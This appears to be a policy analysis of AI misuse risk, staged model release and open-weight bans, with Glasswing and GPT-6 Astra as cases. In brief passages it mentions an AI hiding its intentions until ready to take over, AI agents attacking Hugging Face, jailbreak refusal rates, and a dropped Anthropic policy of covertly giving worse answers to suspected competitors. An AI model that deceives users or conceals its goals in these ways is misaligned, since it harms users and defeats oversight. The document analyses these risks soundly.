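There is little direct evidence on biology, but one study mentioned in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it. Pilz and colleagues explain how attackers could have the advantage even if defenders have the better model. An AI that predicts protein behaviour very well may still not find a cure for a poison that someone designed with a weaker AI.

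In computer security the outlook for defenders is better, at least in theory. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides put more effort into a conflict. In their model of hacking, a system contains *v* unknown flaws. The attacker finds *a* of them and the defender finds and repairs *d*, and each side's discoveries are random. The number that the attacker can use is on average

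*a* × (1 − *d*/*v*).

If the system has ten flaws and both sides search equally well, the results are as follows.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both get better tools, attackers benefit at first because the two rarely find the same flaws. Once each can find more than half of the flaws, further improvement helps defenders, because fewer flaws remain that only attackers find. Both sides of the dispute could therefore be right, since wider access to AI could increase the harm from hacking for some years and then reduce it.

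The turning point comes sooner if attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws. They probably will if they use the same model, which gives defenders a reason to want the model attackers have. Shared blind spots make recipients a weaker check on the leader, as discussed earlier, but they help here because a flaw that neither side can find does no harm.

The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the contest. Programmers add them constantly, and AI now writes a lot of code, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers and AI create them.

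In some conflicts, the attacker keeps gaining however many weapons both sides add. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider missiles fired at a ship that defends itself with missiles of its own. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its target and both sides fire ten, two get through on average. If both fire a hundred, twenty get through. The number keeps rising because the defender can't launch enough interceptors to block every path to the ship.

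Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future research, and biology has features of both cases. Once researchers have found a vaccine, every laboratory can copy the design, much as programmers copy a software fix. But somebody still has to manufacture the vaccine and give it to billions of people, and it may not work for all of them. Buterin proposes filtering the air in buildings to try to cover every path in advance, but giving people AI will not achieve this unless somebody also pays for the filters.

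*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) recounts an older argument, from the legal scholar Peter Swire, that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers. Hackers will probably find the flaws anyway, and publication prompts programmers to repair them. An army, by contrast, would learn little from outsiders by publishing a map of its minefields. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argued that hackers are unlikely to find the same flaws that defenders repair, so defenders gain little by looking for them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model supports his conclusion when both sides find few flaws, but not when they find most of them.

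A good tool also helps defenders only if they use it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the model's reassuring result holds only if organisations invest in defence. Suppose AI lets attackers find eight of the ten flaws, while a hospital with an old system and no security staff still finds two. The attackers can then use 6.4 flaws on average, four times as many as when both sides found two. Wide distribution makes the tools equally available, but attackers have a stronger reason than most hospitals to learn them quickly.

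*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that asking which side the balance favours is less useful than asking how to push it towards defence. The advice makes sense for software, where funding repairs or giving defenders access first could bring the turning point closer. It is harder to apply in biology until researchers know which defences would work against a disease that doesn't yet exist.

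### Whether small disasters would come first

Alexander would not campaign to ban open weights now, because he expects small disasters to bring restrictions before large ones happen. In Astral Codex Ten, he argues that societies hate to prepare for disasters but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, after the first one. He cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID and the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Campaigning for early restrictions uses up political goodwill, so he would do it only where waiting for a small disaster would be too late.

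He thinks an AI takeover meets this condition, because a clever AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He thinks hacking doesn't, because if criminals used open models to do billions of dollars of damage, governments would restrict the models long before the internet collapsed. He finds bioterrorism more frightening but applies the same reasoning. The median bioterrorist attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he expects a ban as soon as an AI-assisted anthrax mailing kills two people.

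Alexander grants one serious objection. Bioterrorism is so rare and AI is improving so fast that nobody may attempt an attack between those two levels. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. In an invented example, a visible attack happens on average once every three years. If effectiveness doubles every four months, the nine doublings take three years, and there is a 37 per cent chance of no attack in that time. If it doubles every month, the nine doublings take nine months, and the chance rises to 78 per cent. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone should be enough to alarm governments.

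His reply is plausible for hacking, where attacks are common and the damage is usually recoverable. It is weaker for biology, because a wave of hacking might lead governments to restrict only models that are good at hacking. Investigators would also have to discover that an attacker had used AI. A hosted service keeps records that could show this, but someone running a private copy can erase its records.

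Even a prompt ban would cover only later releases. Everyone who had downloaded the model the attacker used would still have it, and could retrain it or spend more on running it. Waiting for a warning is therefore reckless if a model could cause a large disaster at the first attempt, though it is reasonable if the worst misuse would be a small disaster.

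## Choosing who receives the system first, and when others follow

Staged release means giving a system first to selected recipients and later to others. It is meant to keep the leading project in check without immediately giving everyone a system they could misuse. The early recipients can start defending themselves while their small number keeps the added risk of misuse low. Whether they can also restrain the developer depends on who they are.

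Software makers, hospitals and power companies can repair their own systems, but rival developers, regulators, courts and foreign governments are better able to notice and act against a bid for dominance. A developer worried mainly about criminals will start with the organisations that have the most to repair, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026.

The developer also has to decide what each group may do with the system. It can run the same weights behind different filters, or give people only the results of the model's work. Since August 2026, some of Anthropic's business customers have been able to get their code scanned by Claude Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but they can't ask the model their own questions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is highest when a user can steer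 the model directly. Restricting customers to results is a sensible way to limit misuse, but it also prevents them from using the model to investigate or plan a defence against its developer.

The rules Anthropic adopted on 6 October 2026 vary both the recipients and the capabilities. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Users per organisation | Target for a decision |
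|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None, because Anthropic reviews each case in depth with the US government |

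A stage can end on a date set in advance, or when the developer trusts its safeguards, defenders have repaired enough flaws, or a rival releases a similar system. Anthropic and OpenAI have both relied mostly on confidence in their own safeguards, which outsiders find hard to check. The share of serious flaws that defenders have repaired would be easier to verify, but if the next stage depended on it, a few slow organisations could delay access for everyone else.

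### The adaptation buffer

Staged release tries to use what Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she defines it as the time gap between frontier models and widely available ones. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can build defences.

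Toner argues that because training keeps getting cheaper, a capability that needs a world-class data centre today may run on a gaming computer a couple of years later. A government can restrict the largest systems by watching a few companies, but to stop anyone from ever getting AI help making smallpox, it would have to watch more people every year. She thinks such a permanent restriction would be invasive and ineffective. A year earlier, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) made a related argument that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as developers multiply, so societies should also reduce the expected harm from capabilities that have spread.

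Many of the defences Toner suggests don't need AI. Governments could teach water and power companies what to expect, plan for recovery from a large cyberattack, screen DNA orders and stockpile protective equipment. She says she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these only as examples.

She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can wait some months or years before openly releasing a model that matches the frontier, and researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities earlier so that work on defences starts sooner. She thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. The trial by Hong and colleagues that summer detected no benefit from AI on its main laboratory measure, so in that case the warning may have come well before the capability.

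Toner admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly or several new threats arrive at once. Somebody might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She adds that her argument is about misuse and doesn't apply to tracking the frontier or to AI systems that escape control.

That limit matters here because the buffer is also the leading project's head start over everyone else. A longer buffer gives people more time to prepare for misuse but leaves them further behind the leader. Staged release can provide that time and still limit the leader's advantage only if the people who might restrain the leader get the system early and everyone else gets it late.

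How much a buffer helps against misuse depends on how long repairs take. Suppose defenders begin repairs on the day a capability first appears, and attackers get the capability when open-weight models catch up, 4 to 7 months later according to the British estimate for cyber tasks. The repair times below are invented.

| Time to repair critical systems | Followers arrive after 4 months | Followers arrive after 7 months |
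|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Finished 1 month early | Finished 4 months early |
| 6 months | Exposed for 2 months | Finished 1 month early |
| 12 months | Exposed for 8 months | Exposed for 5 months |

A late start can use up the whole margin. If the followers take four months to catch up and defenders get the system two months after the capability appears, even a three-month repair finishes a month too late.

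The table shows when the last system is safe, but most systems will be safe before then. Suppose defenders repair systems at a steady rate over *R* months and the buffer lasts *B* months, with *R* longer than *B*. The share still unrepaired when attackers arrive is (*R* − *B*)/*R*, and those systems wait another (*R* − *B*)/2 months on average. Across all systems, the average exposure is therefore

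(*R* − *B*)² / 2*R*.

With a twelve-month repair programme, this is about 2.7 months per system if the followers arrive after four months and 1.0 if they arrive after seven. If repairs took nine months instead, the 2.7 would fall to 1.4. Finishing repairs three months sooner therefore helps nearly as much as delaying the followers by three months, and it doesn't leave anyone further behind the leader.

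### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven other organisations as launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. All of them used the model for defensive work through hosted access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

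On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access.

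The model found flaws much faster than people could repair them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which are often the work of volunteers. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as high or critical. People had checked 1,752 of these and found that 62 per cent were that serious and about 9 per cent weren't real flaws. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had repaired 75.

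Anthropic pointed out that maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that it had probably missed some repairs. But it acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down. It said serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. If that figure covers only flaws already patched, it will rise as maintainers get to the slower ones. Once a patch is released, users still have to install it, which can take much longer.

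Companies repairing their own code did better. In three weeks, customers of the scanning service used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Once a model can find many flaws, having staff to fix them may matter more than having the best model.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, found it strange that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. Mozilla's experience counts somewhat against his first claim, although Mozilla compared Mythos only with an older Claude model. His complaint about the missing details is harder to answer. VulnCheck, a security company, has also questioned whether the flaws are as severe as Claude rated them. The Cloud Security Alliance,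 an industry body, found that maintainers had patched only 97 of the 1,596 flaws, of every severity, that Anthropic had disclosed by 22 May.

In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, but part of the capability spread sooner. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights before the end of July, less than four months after the Mythos announcement. K3 could occasionally complete the same simulated network attack, but not the hardest browser attacks. The buffer was therefore under four months for a weak form of the network attack capability, and longer for the hardest browser attacks. Organisations that joined Glasswing in June had less than two months to prepare for the weak network attack capability.

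Hardly any recipient gained the power to restrain Anthropic. Google builds competing frontier models, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their cloud services, so all three could have put pressure on Anthropic without Mythos. Access to Mythos gave them early knowledge of what an unreleased system could do, which would help them notice a dangerous lead. ENISA and NATO could learn the same thing, though neither can order an American company to stop. The US government can, and did in June with export controls, which didn't depend on having access to the model.

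The repairs offer some protection, since neither criminals nor Anthropic can exploit a flaw once it is fixed. But the developer learns of the flaws first. On 22 May, Anthropic had yet to report 827 confirmed flaws that it estimated to be serious. Nothing suggests that it misused them, but a project that wanted to dominate others would find such a list valuable. Anthropic's launch announcement also called on the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology", so the company wasn't trying to narrow its country's lead.

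According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company still gives the Mythos version of its best model only to vetted organisations, while the public gets the more restricted Fable version.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra much more widely and held back mainly its cyber capabilities. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned that Astra might reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety rules, and on 1 September OpenAI concluded that it had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

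OpenAI began the release on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security work, got access first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were due to follow "in the coming days". Even this short delay annoyed some users, and Altman apologised for it, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

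A smaller group of testers got Astra's full cyber capabilities. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported that this group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the companies. The next stage was Daybreak Blue, one of two tiers that OpenAI had introduced in August in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). OpenAI would open this stage once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration", meaning that the model helped defenders without giving attackers too much.

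Everyone else got a model that is supposed to refuse dangerous cyber requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The actual danger is lower because OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitors accounts, so a persistent attacker may lose access first. But the calculation shows why a high refusal rate alone isn't enough for a public release.

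On 5 November, OpenAI released a more specialised model, first to selected customers in Daybreak Red, the tier for authorised test attacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as better at finding and fixing flaws. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays reports that it had found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox. Reports differ on its work on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. CyberScoop described working attacks for 948 flaws, while TechCrunch described patches for 948 potential issues, at a cost of $1.2 million. CyberScoop said the owners had patched all the flaws. That is a much better repair rate than in Glasswing's first weeks, though OpenAI chose which results to announce.

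Of the known testers, only the US government could clearly have acted as a check on OpenAI. It has the legal power to stop a company, and testing the full version would have shown it what Astra could do. But it could also become OpenAI's partner in a bid for dominance, and early access would then make things worse. Outsiders can't judge whether the testers OpenAI won't name are independent, and protecting infrastructure doesn't give a company authority over OpenAI.

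The wider release did more to spread general capabilities. Journalists, courts and opposition parties could use Astra for research and planning soon after its release, whereas the public had no access to Mythos Preview in April. But OpenAI set the terms of use, and the version available to them might refuse to help them defend against a cyberattack.

### The power of whoever chooses

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argued in July 2026 that a handful of private companies were deciding who could work at the frontier of AI. He accepts that advanced AI could help people make weapons, but objects in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that companies treat restricting access as a safety measure without considering the power it gives them.

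His example is an Anthropic policy under which Claude could have given worse answers to users who appeared to be training a competing system, without telling them. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski says that "good intentions are not a governance system", though he thinks many leaders of these companies are thoughtful people.

The objection is especially serious for a proposal meant to restrain the leading project, because the project would choose who gets the means to oppose it. It can leave out rivals and critics without giving a reason, and the recipients it chooses may hesitate to criticise it for fear of losing access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. It also generally keeps records of how participants use the models, so if a recipient used them to plan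 resistance to Anthropic, Anthropic would probably have a record of the plans. These records are useful against criminals, and a developer that kept none would find it very hard to stage a release safely.

Konwinski wants a research commons in which universities, companies and public bodies share computers and state-of-the-art models. He concedes that it couldn't match the largest laboratories' budgets. It therefore couldn't win a race against them, but it could give independent experts enough experience of advanced systems to recognise a dangerous lead. That would depend on where its models came from, because a commons that relied on hosted access from the leader would have the same weakness as any other customer.

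An outside body could choose the recipients instead. Anthropic has suggested that an independent organisation, with members from companies and governments, might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing. To act as a check on the developer, such a body would have to admit some rivals, foreign regulators and critics, and the developer would have to give up the right to remove them on its own. The body could also run its own copy of the model so that the developer couldn't switch it off, though a second copy would give thieves another target. The body would also become powerful. A government agency in this role, for instance, could favour its own country. After the export controls ended, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that the US government had approved.

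A fixed schedule reduces the gatekeeper's power because recipients know when their turn will come, but repairs may not be finished by then. Under a hypothetical compromise, the developer would have to release the system after six months unless an outside body found that fewer than 80 per cent of critical systems were ready. The body could extend the stage once, by three months. Shortening the schedule as AI progress sped up would help others keep up with the leader, but faster progress doesn't by itself make power companies repair their systems faster.

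American laboratories want Congress to exempt them from competition law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes granting the exemption to laboratories that commit to publishing the weights of capable models on a predictable schedule. Each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before publication. The institute admits that it may be hard to find models that can compete with Chinese ones and be published safely without putting a company's trade secrets at risk.

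The proposal has an advantage over a voluntary promise, since a laboratory that stopped publishing would presumably lose something it values. It would also let recipients keep their copies. But while the proposal's regular releases would help others catch up with the leader, its cooperation against distillation would make that harder. The exemption could also bring the leading laboratories closer together, although rivalry gives them a reason to expose one another.

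Timing is another difficulty, because an American open release a year behind the frontier would attract few users if Chinese open models are only four to seven months behind. A release after three months would leave even less time for repairs than the shortest buffer in the example above. The independent evaluation might also block the capabilities most useful for resisting the leader, such as advanced hacking. The public would then get open models that are valuable for ordinary work but give it little new power to restrain anyone.

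### Staging when someone else publishes the weights

A developer controls the length of a stage only until somebody else publishes a comparable model. After that, attackers have that model's capability and can remove its safeguards, while many defenders may still be waiting for approval. Some security researchers already say that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open weights, according to The Vanguard USA's account of TechCrunch's reporting.

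A developer should therefore move to the next stage, at least for defenders, when comparable weights are released, and should decide this separately for each capability. Once K3 could carry out network attacks, a developer gained less by withholding that ability from defenders. K3 failed at the hardest stage of browser exploitation, so restrictions there could still gain time. Defenders with a better model than K3 would also be more likely to find flaws first. Toner agrees that frontier models can in some cases help people defend against weaker ones, but she treats this as one part of using the buffer well.

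Governments could test a model before anyone releases it. thezvi reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that in the summer of 2026 the White House sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a draft framework for testing frontier models. The framework was officially voluntary, though he expected it to be mandatory in practice. Altman told reporters in Washington that he was open to mandatory testing before release, depending on its form.

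Testing of this kind could give the developer less control over timing, provided that a bad result can delay a release. The government would also learn what the leading projects can do. But developers other than these three companies published Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. A framework that covers only American developers of closed models can make their releases more careful, but someone in another country could still end the buffer early.

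This is why some people consider a ban on open weights. In *Where the Weight Lies*, which appeared in the legal publication Lawfare, Meyers and two co-authors (2026) ask what a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty (a country's control over the technology it depends on). The answers depend on what the ban forbids.

| What a government forbids | Whom it could stop | Who could carry on |
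|---|---|---|
| Use of Chinese models by American companies | Companies that obey American law | Criminals and users elsewhere |
| Publication by American developers | American developers | Chinese and other foreign developers |
| Downloads from websites under its control | People who rely on those sites | Foreign sites and anyone who already has a copy |
| Publication anywhere, under a treaty | Developers in countries that enforce the treaty | Developers elsewhere and anyone who already has a copy |

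The United States has considered measures like the first. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department thought about putting several Chinese laboratories on a trade blacklist, which would effectively have required American companies to get a licence to use their models. The Treasury secretary has also threatened sanctions. Such measures might reduce Chinese developers' income and influence, but they would do little to stop an attacker. They would also have taken GLM-5.2 away from defenders like Hugging Face.

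A treaty would do more, but it would be hard to enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, but was somewhat enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium. No such physical bottleneck limits the spread of published weights. Advanced chips are a bottleneck for training frontier models and, for now, for running a model as large as K3, but the hardware needed for any given capability keeps shrinking. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

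A ban also has little support in the industry. Amodei wrote in July that Anthropic had never asked for one and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He preferred controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. The tests would affect staging most directly, because a government could forbid the publication of a model that failed. It would have to do so before the release, and other governments would have to do the same. OpenAI, Google and xAI later signed the July letter in favour of open weights, according to thezvi, who thinks the letter is empty and that the companies gave up nothing by signing it.

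Congress has also considered an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down a model or cut off its customers in an emergency. As thezvi points out, nobody can build such a switch for weights that other people have downloaded, and the bill covers only hosted models.

Countries other than the United States and China would lose the most independence under a ban on open models. Their governments would have to build their own models or rent foreign ones, and another order like the one against Fable 5 could cut off access to the rented models.

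Even a widely evaded ban might lengthen the buffer. If it meant that comparable weights became available after seven months instead of four, the average exposure in the twelve-month repair programme would fall from 2.7 months to 1.0. But everyone without privileged access would fall further behind the leading project during those three extra months.
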